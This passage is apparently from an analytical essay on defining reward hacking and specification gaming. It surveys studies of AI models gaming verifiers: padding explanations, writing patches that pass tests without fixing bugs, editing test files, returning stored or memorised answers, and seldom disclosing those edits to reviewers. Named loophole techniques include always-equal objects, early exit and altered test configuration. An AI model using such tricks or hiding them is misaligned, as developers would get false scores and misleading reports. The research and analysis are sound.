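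Rajput and colleagues also compared two remedies in a simulation where the verifier accepted whatever the student did in a fixed blind region. With neither remedy, 25 per cent of delivered answers were wrong after training. Randomly auditing 40 per cent of items and using the results in training lowered this only to 22 per cent, because most audits landed on items that the verifier could already judge. Using four verifiers with separate blind regions, any of which could reject an answer, lowered it to 14 per cent but required four times as much verification. The simulated blind regions were independent of each other. Real language models are less independent, as Yin argues, so four of them would probably help less.

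### Scoring the same outputs with an exact measure

An answer key shows only whether the final answer is right. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure exactly how good a model's reasons are. They used small programs that decide whether to allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features determined each decision. They asked a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain decisions and scored each explanation on whether it cited the features that mattered and no others.

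They then trained the model for 150 steps against several flawed verifiers, while the exact measure scored every output without affecting training. One flawed verifier rewarded sufficiency, meaning the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features cannot lower this score. Suppose three features matter and an explanation cites those three and five others. Its sufficiency is perfect, but only 3/8 of the cited features matter. The exact measure combines that precision with a recall of 1, giving 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1), or about 0.55.

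The model learned to pad its explanations in this way. In one run, the sufficiency score reached 0.940 on 96 test cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training, and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a second run. The researchers had predicted this increase before the first run, though they did not timestamp the prediction. The table gives the final true scores, with two figures where they ran the training twice. All runs started at a true score of 0.731.

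| Verifier used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact measure | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Relevant features cited, no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
| Decision only, ignoring the reasons | 0.714 |
| Some features grouped together | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| One rule of the program missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |

Some of the cruder verifiers did little harm. One could not distinguish between features in the same group, but it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the model improved, though one of its two runs fell further behind the exact measure than the researchers had predicted. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because almost every output stated the right decision and got full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

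These differences partly showed up before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote sample explanations of known quality, including precise, incomplete and padded ones, and measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. The decision-only verifier did so 50 per cent of the time (no better than chance), the sufficiency verifier 21 per cent, and the verifier with grouped features 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the group. The decision-only verifier had the highest rate but taught the model almost nothing, so a high rate did not mean that the model would learn a particular trick. That also depended on whether the verifier tended to overrate explanations and whether the model could easily produce the overrated ones.

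The padding appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software, models and settings, but the harm was smaller. In the original runs, training on sufficiency produced a true score 0.218 lower than training on the exact measure. In ten further runs, the gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, and in three of them it was within two standard errors of zero. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including the amount of training and the model's numerical precision, but none accounted for it. The model's starting ability affected whether harm appeared: when they trained a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, to a better starting score, the gap rose from 0.017 to 0.087.

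Of these studies, this one shows most clearly what changed during training, because the exact measure scored the same outputs as the flawed verifier and the extra features account for the gap. It is less clear whether the padded explanations are blind-spot passes. The sufficiency verifier received the full list of cited features, and its rule gave the right result for what it measured. It would have passed the explanation even with the information that five of the features were irrelevant, so relative to the verifier this is a wrong reward, as with the boat in the lagoon. But a developer who relied on the score as a sign of a good explanation would have missed the padding, and would probably have objected if they had known about it, so the success depended on a blind spot in the developer rather than in the verifier.

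The verifier with grouped features could not tell certain features apart, but training mostly did not exploit this blind spot. Showing that a particular success depended on a blind spot therefore requires rescoring that success as well as measuring what the verifier misses.

### Checks that robotics researchers have not yet run

For physical robots there is usually no answer key or exact measure, so people or other models have to supply the second opinion. *No Free Checker*, whose literature search ended in early July 2026, found that researchers usually validate a verifier by how often it agrees with people on a fixed set of recordings, but often don't report how often the people were wrong. The survey also describes a benchmark in which leading AI models judging robot behaviour called a failed attempt to open a drawer a success. People judged the same tasks easily, which suggests that the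 models had the information but did not use it.

Agreement on one kind of recording may not hold on another. One group tested the same verifier on real video and on AI-generated video of the same tasks, and its accuracy differed by eight percentage points. The group attributed the difference to visual errors in the generated video. A check on the hand could have the same problem if it replaced the missing side view with a generated one.

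Fixed recordings have another weakness, because a policy that trains against a verifier gradually moves towards whatever that verifier wrongly accepts. The survey found no shared benchmark that measures how easily a policy can exploit each robot verifier, and it proposes a way to start measuring this without one. Researchers would score a robot's attempts with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers that the robot never trained against. At regular points in training, they would report the share of the training verifier's passes that the panel rejects. They would also report how much of the improvement the panel confirms, calculated as the change in the panel's score divided by the change in the training verifier's score.

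In the earlier example with two cameras, a reliable panel with a side view would reject 30 of the 70 passes from before the extra week of training (43 per cent) and 75 of the 95 from after (79 per cent). The front camera's pass rate rose by 25 points while the panel's fell by 20, so the ratio is −20/25, or −0.8. A panel that watched only the front camera would pass the same hovering attempts as the original evaluator, so its ratio would be 1 and the whole improvement would seem real.

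## Honest mistakes, selection and whether the AI must know

A programmer who misreads a bug report may write a fix that works for ordinary inputs and fails for unusual ones. If the project's tests cover only ordinary inputs, the fix meets all three conditions for a blind-spot pass: the tests accept it, it doesn't do the task, and tests that applied the same standard to unusual inputs would reject it. But the programmer believed the fix was correct and wasn't trying to get around the tests. Most people would call this a mistake, and critics object that the blind-spot test is too broad because it counts this as an exploit.

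Supporters can reply that the fix isn't a legitimate solution either, so the test has only grouped two kinds of bad solution together. The difference between them still matters for predicting what a programmer will do once somebody adds the missing tests. One who made an honest mistake will probably correct it, whereas one who was looking for gaps may look for another.

### How often test suites accept wrong code

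Test suites accept a lot of wrong code, but an often-quoted figure for this doesn't measure honest mistakes. Arunkumar and colleagues, among others, cite a finding that 28.5 per cent of tasks in SWE-bench Verified accept an incorrect patch (a set of changes to a program's code). The figure comes from an early version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), and Rajan revised it in November 2026.

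Rajan gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 the description of a bug, the tests that a fix had to pass and the first 30 lines of the true fix, and asked it to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. At least one patch passed for 14 of 49 tasks (28.6 per cent). In three of those, the only passing patches were the true fix or a trivial variation of it. In the other 11 (22.4 per cent of all tasks), a passing patch behaved differently from the true fix on some input. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found such patches for 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each of three runs.

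The rate therefore depends on both the tests and who is looking for gaps in them. It also depends on what counts as wrong, because two valid fixes can handle an unmentioned input differently. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the stronger model's average falls from 57.8 to 21.8 per cent of tasks.

*Veritas*, an audit of another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, reports that for 36 of its 106 tasks, the official checks gave full marks to the correct fix with one piece removed. Such an incomplete fix is closer to an ordinary mistake, since a programmer could easily forget one piece, but the audit doesn't measure how often that happens.

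That requires patches from somebody who was trying to do the task. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) re-examined patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. They wrote new tests for code that the old tests had not exercised, then produced plausible wrong patches and added tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 19.78 per cent of the patches that had passed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 per cent. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) gives the counts as 2,184 of 11,041 and warns that stronger tests can also reject valid fixes. Before their main evaluation, Yu and colleagues found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of one particular fix. They revised or removed those tests, but some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be correct.

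*RoboBugBench* (2026) lists other audits of the same benchmark, whose results vary widely because they count different things. One reports that 77 per cent of tasks accept at least one incorrect patch, and another that 29.6 per cent of passing patches behave differently from the true fix.

Rajan also studied patches that an agent had written to fix bugs. A research group had collected 5,016 records of this work to train a new model, keeping each one because its patch passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches alongside the true fixes and found that 169 gave a different answer on a case mentioned in the bug description. A language model then reviewed the 169. It judged 60 of them wrong, or 6.9 per cent of the 873, and 91 harmless, with differences in things like ordering or formatting, and it could not decide about the other 18. Counting every patch that either of two model reviewers judged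 wrong raises the figure to 10.5 per cent, though no person checked the labels.

| Where the patches came from | Wrong code that passed |
|---|---|
| A model trying to pass SWE-bench Verified without fixing the bug | 11 of 49 tasks |
| A stronger model trying the same | 28 or 29 of 49 tasks |
| The true DeepSWE fix with one piece removed | 36 of 106 tasks |
| Leading agents attempting SWE-bench Verified | up to 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches |
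| An agent's work, kept as training data | 60 of 873 passing patches |
| Agents on the public DeepSWE leaderboard | 12 of 1,344 passing patches |

The last row is also from Rajan, with a model as the judge. Together with the *Veritas* result, it suggests that a benchmark can have gaps in about a third of its tasks while fewer than 1 per cent of the patches that pass are wrong, so the number of gaps in a test suite is a poor guide to how many mistakes get through.

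The 60 wrong fixes in the training data seem to include both honest mistakes and deliberate exploits. One was supposed to load 589 lexers, programs that split text into its parts, but loaded only 400, which looks like an oversight. Another identified the tests by their random seeds and returned answers from a table that the agent had written in advance, which would be hard to do by accident. The blind-spot test gives both the same label, and so do Moya and colleagues, who call every accepted error a hack. By that definition, any programmer whose bug got past the tests would be an exploiter.

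### Requiring knowledge or purpose

One way to repair the test is to say that a pass relying on an evaluator's blind spot is an exploit only if the system knew that its solution failed and would pass anyway, or chose the solution for that reason. NIST doesn't need this condition to judge whether a measurement is valid, but anyone who wants "exploit" to imply blame will probably want it.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried to measure such knowledge as it formed. They trained language models on programming problems, with an incomplete test suite as the reward, and scored the same programs with a complete suite that had no effect on training. The incomplete suite had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before a test could fail, or add a configuration file that changed how the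 tests ran. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80 per cent on the incomplete suite and less than 10 per cent on the complete one.

At regular points in training, they showed the model a problem with a finished program and asked it three questions:

- Does the program really solve the problem?
- Would a limited evaluator be likely to accept it?
- Is there a concrete way in which it could pass and still fail the task?

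Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5, and people who audited a sample agreed with their labels 92 per cent of the time. A model with 14 billion parameters learned to judge correctness at about step 27 of training, to predict the verdict at about step 47, and to explain a loophole at about step 103. It began hacking frequently at about step 164, so in this case the knowledge came before frequent hacking.

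Beigi and colleagues also found that the model's written reasoning about a fixed set of hacks changed. At step 40, the model treated 82 per cent of them as correct solutions and admitted that 11 per cent were wrong. By step 200, it treated 14 per cent as correct and admitted that 74 per cent were wrong. For example, it first described the object that equals anything as a way to make sure the output matched the target. Later it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

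Under the knowledge requirement, the same program is thus an honest mistake at step 40 and an exploit at step 200. Supporters of the requirement can welcome this result, because spending a forged banknote is dishonest only if the spender knows it is forged. However, a developer who wants to stop the hacking would rather know about the program at step 40.

Asking the model whether a "limited" evaluator would accept a program hints that the evaluator misses something, so the answers may make the model look more aware than it was when it wrote the program. The hint can't explain why the answers improved during training, since the questions stayed the same. The model's written reasoning, by contrast, understates its awareness. Of the understanding of loopholes that direct questions brought out, 32.7 per cent was missing from the reasoning the model wrote while working.

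A model can also know about a loophole without using it. When the researchers replaced the faulty reward with the complete suite, the hacking rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps, while the measure of knowledge hardly changed. They also found some evidence that the knowledge contributes to hacking. Removing the patterns of internal activity linked to the three abilities cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, with little effect on the model's coding accuracy when no evaluator was involved. But the removal also made ordinary failures more common, so it did more than remove a motive for cheating.

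The audit in *OWE-Bench* looks for purpose in an agent's commands. The auditors accept stated reasoning as supporting evidence but never require it, because some models reveal far more of their reasoning than others. They found attempted exploits in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3 per cent). They left out eleven borderline cases, including one in which an agent took its own measurements with an edited copy of a checking program.

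Mistakes were much more common. On the software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every check available to the agent and then scored zero on the hidden cases. The agents also seem to have expected their work to succeed. When the researchers asked the models to forecast their hidden scores from the records of their runs, all fourteen overestimated, by 21 points on average. We would expect such overestimates if most of the failures were honest mistakes, though they don't prove it.

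Even an agent's commands leave some doubt about its purpose. One task was to speed up MicroPython, a version of Python for small devices, and the agents had practice programs to test their work on. Gemini 4 Argon wrote special fast paths for functions it could see in the practice material, and the auditors counted this as an exploit. GPT-6.1 Sol sped up the practice programs instead of the language itself, which *OWE-Bench* describes as a failure to allow for unseen conditions. Both agents tuned their work to the examples they had, so their purposes may not have been very different.

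### Two cases without a mind

If an exploit requires the AI to know that it is fooling someone, the standard example, OpenAI's simulated hand, does not count as one. The hand ran on a small trained controller that received no information about the people who judged the clips, and OpenAI's account contains no evidence that it had any notion of a viewer. It therefore cannot have known that hovering would fool anyone.

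Another case comes from digital evolution, in which researchers run small programs, called organisms, that copy themselves with random changes and compete with each other. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, includes one from the computer scientist Charles Ofria. He wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, so he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

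Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. These organisms passed the test and then copied themselves faster in the main population. Ofria changed the test environment so that its inputs varied as they did in the main one. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by tracking the copying speed of each lineage in the main population.

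The organisms that stopped copying were blind-spot passes because Ofria's test accepted them even though they did not meet his condition. The same rule rejected such organisms once he applied it to their speed outside the test environment. They look more like cheats than the hand does, because they behaved differently under test than elsewhere, while the hand simply hovered. But they were short programs with no beliefs about tests or Ofria, so the knowledge requirement excludes them too.

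### Requiring selection

The hand's hovering and the organisms' halting both first appeared by chance, passed because the evaluator missed something, and became more common as a result. This suggests a different repair, under which a blind-spot pass is an exploit only if training or some other search favoured the behaviour because it passed in this way. Biologists reason similarly when they say that a moth's colour is for concealment. They mean that better-hidden moths survived and bred, which does not require a moth to know what it looks like.

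The definition now excludes the programmer with the sincere fix, because no process had rewarded her for fixes of that kind, and it includes the hand and the organisms. The selection requirement also fits the common use of "reward hacking" for exploits of the reward that trained a model.

To show that selection occurred, we need to know what would have happened with a better evaluator. Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment on explanations provides this comparison. The model padded its explanations when it trained on the sufficiency verifier. Training on a different verifier with the same weakness also raised the average number of features it cited, from 6.1 to 7.4. When the reward came from the exact measure, the average fell from 5.3 to 3.9. The padding therefore came from the reward and not from training in general.

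Moya and colleagues' analysis helps to separate errors that training favours from errors that merely become more common along with everything else that passes. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Accepted errors make up p × q of all responses, and they grow at the rate

q × (growth of p) + p × (growth of q).

Correct responses grow at the rate

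(1 − q) × (growth of p) − p × (growth of q).

Suppose that the acceptance rate, p, is 50 per cent and rising by 10 points per hundred steps, and that q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong, is 20 per cent. If q is constant, accepted errors are rising by 2 points per hundred steps and accepted correct responses by 8, so the mixture stays the same. If q is rising by 30 points per hundred steps, accepted errors are rising by 17 points and accepted correct responses are falling by 7, although p is rising at the same rate. A rising q is good evidence that training favours the errors over correct work. A constant q is harder to interpret, because the errors still earn reward that a better verifier would have withheld.

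Honest mistakes can also be selected. The 60 wrong fixes in Rajan's sample became training data because they passed weak tests, so a model trained on them learned from the oversights as well as the tricks. Rajan makes no claim about how this affected the model. If the model learned to handle only the cases that tests usually cover, that habit would be an exploit under the selection requirement, even if every mistake behind it was honest. Supporters of the requirement can accept this, because the hand learned to hover in much the same way. It does mean that "exploit" describes habits better than single attempts.

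Selection can also happen within one task. Suppose each attempt by an honest programmer has a 20 per cent chance of being right, a 10 per cent chance of being wrong in a way the tests miss, and a 70 per cent chance of failing the tests. If she makes one attempt, she has a 10 per cent chance of delivering wrong code that passes the tests. If she keeps making fresh attempts until one passes, that chance rises to a third with no change in her intentions, because a third of the attempts that pass are wrong.

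*OWE-Bench* reports a related effect from choosing the best of eight attempts by their scores on the visible cases. This achieved 71 per cent of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought in physical engineering, but only 34 per cent in software, partly because some attempts scored perfectly on the visible cases and failed on the hidden ones.

Most programmers run their tests, change the code and run them again, so most programming involves a little of this selection. The requirement needs a threshold for how much selection is enough, and any threshold will look arbitrary near the boundary.

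### Models that never trained on the evaluator

The selection requirement is hardest to apply when a model faces an evaluator for the first time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such cases. METR had tested its tasks on people and AI agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult. Even so, recent models often raised their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by obtaining the answer the scorer used for checking. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the scorer compared the result with a known correct answer. A program that simply returned the stored answer would pass this check without calculating anything.

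METR evaluates models that other organisations have trained, so its scoring had not shaped these models. If an exploit requires selection involving the same evaluator, copying the stored answer is not an exploit, which is hard to believe.

Supporters of the requirement can answer that the tendency came from earlier training on evaluators with similar gaps. Beigi and colleagues provide some support for this. Partway through training, they made copies of their model and closed two of the three loopholes in each. Soon, between 85 and 91 per cent of the copies' hacks used whichever loophole remained. They trained another copy on the complete suite for 80 steps, which nearly eliminated hacking, and then restored the faulty reward. Frequent hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The training had evidently left an ability that could transfer from one loophole to another.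 But all these copies kept training on the new reward, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a model that is tested once by a new evaluator. People outside the company that trained a model also usually can't inspect its training record, so they couldn't tell whether a particular case qualified.

Online discussion of the terminology has also produced an argument that training history should be irrelevant. Suppose you build a task with an automatic score and lend it to a friend, who runs a model on it. The model scores highly by doing something you plainly did not want. It would be odd if you had to ask your friend whether the score had also been used for training before you could say whether the model had gamed your task. It would be odder still if your answer depended on whether you had ever meant anyone to train on the score.

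The argument is persuasive about the behaviour, but some useful words depend on how something came about. If two students hand in identical paragraphs but only one copied, only that student has committed plagiarism. One compromise is to reserve "reward hacking" for training and use "specification gaming" for both training and later evaluations. That settles what to call METR's cases but leaves open how they differ from honest mistakes.

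The two requirements can be combined, so that a blind-spot pass is an exploit if the behaviour occurred at least partly because it would pass despite failing the task. The hand and the organisms meet this condition through selection, while a model that works out a trick during a single test meets it through its own reasoning or purpose. The combined requirement therefore covers the hand without assuming it has a mind, as well as tricks found on a first encounter, for which no training record is needed.

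A sincere programmer who runs the tests is still a difficult case. With complete tests, she would have seen the failure and kept working, so the gap helps explain why she delivered a wrong fix. But it explains why her mistake survived, not why she made it, whereas with the hand, the gap explains why the policy came to hover at all. This distinction is clear enough for a programmer who writes one fix and runs the tests twice. It is much less clear for an agent that works for hours, makes hundreds of small changes and keeps whichever ones pass the tests, because the finished program may fail in a way that no single change was meant to cause.

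## Gaming in full view, and tasks where appearance is the goal

Sincere mistakes suggest that the blind-spot test is too broad, but it also seems too narrow. Two of the best-known AI exploits earned high scores even though the scoring program had an accurate record of the behaviour it was rewarding.

### The flipped brick and the circling boat

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Duplo brick and stack it on another. An arm that moves at random almost never stacks two bricks, so they added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the first one. In one early version, the arm flipped the brick over to collect the grasping reward. The formula for that reward used the wrong reference point on the brick, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face. Turning the brick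 upside down raises that face without lifting the brick.

The simulation had the exact position and orientation of both bricks, and the formula correctly calculated what it was written to calculate. Popov and colleagues describe another failed version in which the arm did not stack the bricks, because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. Here too, the information was complete and the fault was in which behavior was rewarded.

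The circling boat in CoastRunners, a game that awards points for hitting targets, is a similar case. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets just as they reappeared, while repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats.

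Better information can correct an error of sight, which is a mistake about what happened. It can't correct an error of valuation, in which a wrong reward assigns the wrong worth to something the evaluator has registered correctly. The boat therefore fails the test's rejection condition, and so does the brick if we treat the formula as the evaluator.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small example of each error. In their boat race, the agent moves around a square track of eight cells, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. Each step costs 1 point, and entering an arrow cell in the arrow's direction earns 3, so a lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Stepping on and off a single arrow four times also takes eight steps and earns 4 points. The designers keep a separate score, which the agent never receives, that rewards clockwise moves and penalises anticlockwise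 ones. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) points out that this score stays at zero for an agent that steps on and off one arrow.

In the companion task, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for those that appear watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which hides the dry ones. If we replace the apparent number of watered tomatoes with the real number and keep the reward per tomato the same, wearing the bucket no longer increases the agent's reward. The boat race can't be corrected this way because the program already records every move accurately.

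Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave both tasks to language models. In the tomato task, GPT-5-mini earned an average reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of 3.41. In the boat race, they show it moving back and forth between two cells even as it acknowledged this in its written reasoning. They call this reward hacking, but the evidence is weaker than for the tomatoes. GPT-5-mini's average reward in the race was 9.43, whereas Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps, earned 24.07. The prompts also left out the goal and the reward rules, so GPT-5-mini may have misjudged the task. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96.

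### The claim that a reward "cannot see" what it leaves out

Supporters of the test can try to argue that it covers the boat after all, because the boat's score "cannot see" the finishing line. Moya and colleagues similarly call a verifier's feedback "blind to correctness". On this wider reading, an evaluator has a blind spot wherever its rule omits something that matters.

The wider reading makes the rejection condition empty. For the hand, we add a side view and ask the evaluator to apply the same standard. For the boat, we would have to add a rule against circling, which we could get only from the designers' idea of a genuine success. If we may add any rule that separates a failure from the genuine successes, we can always add "reject whatever is not a genuine success", and every accepted failure meets the condition. The test would then check only whether the proxy, which is what the evaluator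 rewards, differs from the goal. The two do differ for the boat, but Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming already covers that case without referring to what the evaluator can see.

It would also make the test less useful for deciding what to fix. An evaluator with faulty instructions would count as having a blind spot, so someone might add another camera when the instructions need rewriting.

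A narrower defence works better for the brick than for the boat. In the reward that Popov and colleagues finally used, the brick counts as grasped when it is at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they note is possible only if the arm is holding it. They were using height as an indicator of grasping, and an indicator can miss things. If we measure height from a better point on the brick and keep the same threshold, turning the brick over should no longer count as a grasp, so the flip looks more like the result of a blind spot in the evaluator.

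This defence relies on the researchers' standard, because nothing in the formula represents holding. The researchers were not fooled for long either, since they show the flipped brick in their video. The defence also doesn't help with the boat, whose score would stay the same however precisely the game measured its targets. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling, but that feedback would come from an evaluator with a different standard.

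### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

The train puzzles that Helff and colleagues gave to language models fall between the brick and boat examples. The verifier checked only the labels of the given trains, so some models listed those labels instead of finding the rule that determined them.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5-nano gave 368 answers that passed the original check and failed once the trains had new names, while the full GPT-5 gave 4. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Models not trained on automatic checks gave none, though the researchers only presumed that the OpenAI models in this group lacked such training. Two of the three Olmo models trained on such checks also gave none, so this training does not always produce the shortcut.

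Supporters of the test would call this an error of sight, because the verifier had no information about how an answer behaves under different names, and the same checking procedure rejects the lists once the names change. Critics would call it an error of valuation, because the verifier's rule required only correct labels on these trains, which the lists supplied, and the renamed puzzle adds a requirement. Helff and colleagues' description of models exploiting "what the verifier fails to enforce" fits the critics' reading.

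The readings differ over whether the verifier's standard was correct labels on the given trains or on any trains with the same features. The program cannot settle this, because someone with either standard would have written the same original check. The task's instruction to find the underlying pattern favours the supporters, but it is evidence of what the puzzle's author wanted, not of the verifier's standard.

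The training results don't settle the question either. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps. When the reward came from the original check, the scores on the original and renamed puzzles diverged at around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points, where the maximum reward was 10. When the reward came from the renamed check, the gap stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that the weaker original check caused the shortcut, but both sides would expect a model to stop listing labels once lists no longer earned reward.

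The lists also differ in how likely they are to fool a person. GPT-5-mini answered one puzzle by naming eastbound trains one after another, which any reader can see is not a rule. GPT-5's answer to another was written in the form of a rule, which required a train to have one of several individually named cars, and a hurried reader could mistake this for a real pattern. The verifier passed both answers.

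### Shortcuts that an agent reports

An agent can also tell people about its shortcut. Suppose it cannot solve a programming problem, so it stores the expected outputs for the visible tests and explains this in a comment. The program passes because the test suite doesn't check comments. If a suite with more inputs would have failed the program, this is a blind-spot pass relative to the original suite. People who think exploits require deception would not call it an exploit, since the comment tells developers the truth. But the score is still wrong, and a developer who reads only the scores won't learn about the shortcut.

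An experiment from August 2026 suggests that agents seldom volunteer this information. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected some valid answers. Four conditions varied whether the agents had a tool for reporting problems to a human reviewer and whether they had a written policy against reward hacking. A fifth added only a brief instruction to the prompt. Each model attempted each problem five times per condition, for 360 attempts per condition.

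An attempt counted as reward hacking if the agent stored answers in its program or edited the test files, even if the program it submitted was correct. A language model inspected the programs for stored answers, and comparing the test files before and after each attempt revealed any edits.

| Condition | Attempts with reward hacking | Attempts with edited test files | Attempts that used the reporting tool |
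|---|---|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% | 35 | not available |
| Reporting tool only | 15.0% | 22 | 16.4% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | 23 | not available |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% | 15 | 26.4% |
| Instruction in the prompt only | 16.9% | 44 | not available |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking, and the remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. The share of problems solved hardly changed, from 50.6 per cent with neither to 52.5 per cent with both. The results come from nine problems in one benchmark. Agents with the tool were also told in their prompts that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so some of the effect may come from that advice.

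Agents raised a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 797 of the 1,800 attempts, but in their submitted answers in only 213. The gap was wider for edits to the test files. Agents made 95 such edits in the first four conditions and disclosed only 3 in their answers. They were more candid when they used the reporting tool. Of 154 reports, 153 correctly identified the fault in the tests, and in 152 of these attempts the agent did not hack.

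Whether a test edit counts as a failure can also depend on what the developer wanted. In 70 of the 95 cases, independent checks found that the submitted program was correct. If the task was only to write a correct program, these were successes and cannot be blind-spot passes, whether or not the agent disclosed the edit. If the task also required agents to leave the tests alone, as the written policy did, they were failures. In 10 other cases, an agent edited the tests and a wrong program passed, which is a failure under either reading of the task.

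### When looking right is the task

Sometimes nobody objects when a success depends on what people cannot see. For example, a theatre orders a house for a play, and a carpenter builds a painted front with nothing behind it. The audience accepts it as a house, but spectators who went backstage would say that it was not one. A loose version of the test, which depends only on whether the judges would change their minds after learning more, would therefore count the set as an exploit.

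The full test does not count a stage-set house as an exploit, because work that relies on an evaluator's blind spot to pass must also fail the intended task. The set did what the theatre wanted, which was to look like a house from the seats. Similarly, programs that draw three-dimensional scenes usually skip surfaces the viewer cannot see, because drawing them would take time without changing the picture.

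The robot hand would also be legitimate if the task were different. Suppose a film-maker needs a two-second shot in which a robot appears to hold a ball, and doesn't need a robot that can grasp. A hand that hovers in front of the ball gives her the shot. The movement, the camera and the viewers' false belief could all be the same as in OpenAI's case, but the hand would succeed because the intended outcome is different.

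The 2017 work on human comparisons left out the usual penalty for large torques because viewers cannot see them. A simulated robot could then walk well on screen while straining its motors, and viewers might think less of it if they knew. But the strain did not make the walk a failure, because the researchers had removed torque from the task. The same strain probably would make the walk a failure for a physical robot whose owner has to pay for new motors.

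Even when appearance is the goal, work can pass only because the evaluator has a blind spot. A director who checks a stage set only from the front row may miss a bare plywood edge that people in the upper seats can see. The set then looks wrong to part of the audience, and she would reject it if she checked it from there. If an actor has to stand on the painted house's balcony, the balcony must also be strong enough to hold the actor, which no spectator can judge by looking.

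The intended outcome therefore determines both which attempts are genuine successes and what to ask the evaluator once they know more. Spectators who have been backstage will say that a stage set isn't a house, but they will still agree that it looked like one from their seats. The person running the test has to know whether the theatre wanted a house or only the appearance of one.

Sometimes nobody has decided whether appearance is the goal. Suppose a client orders a picture of a new kitchen, and the artist distorts the proportions to make the room look larger. The picture succeeds if she wanted something attractive for a brochure. It fails if she meant to order cupboards from it, and in that case she accepted it only because she didn't notice the distortion. If she never considered whether the proportions had to be accurate, we can't determine from any hidden fact about the picture whether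 the artist exploited her.
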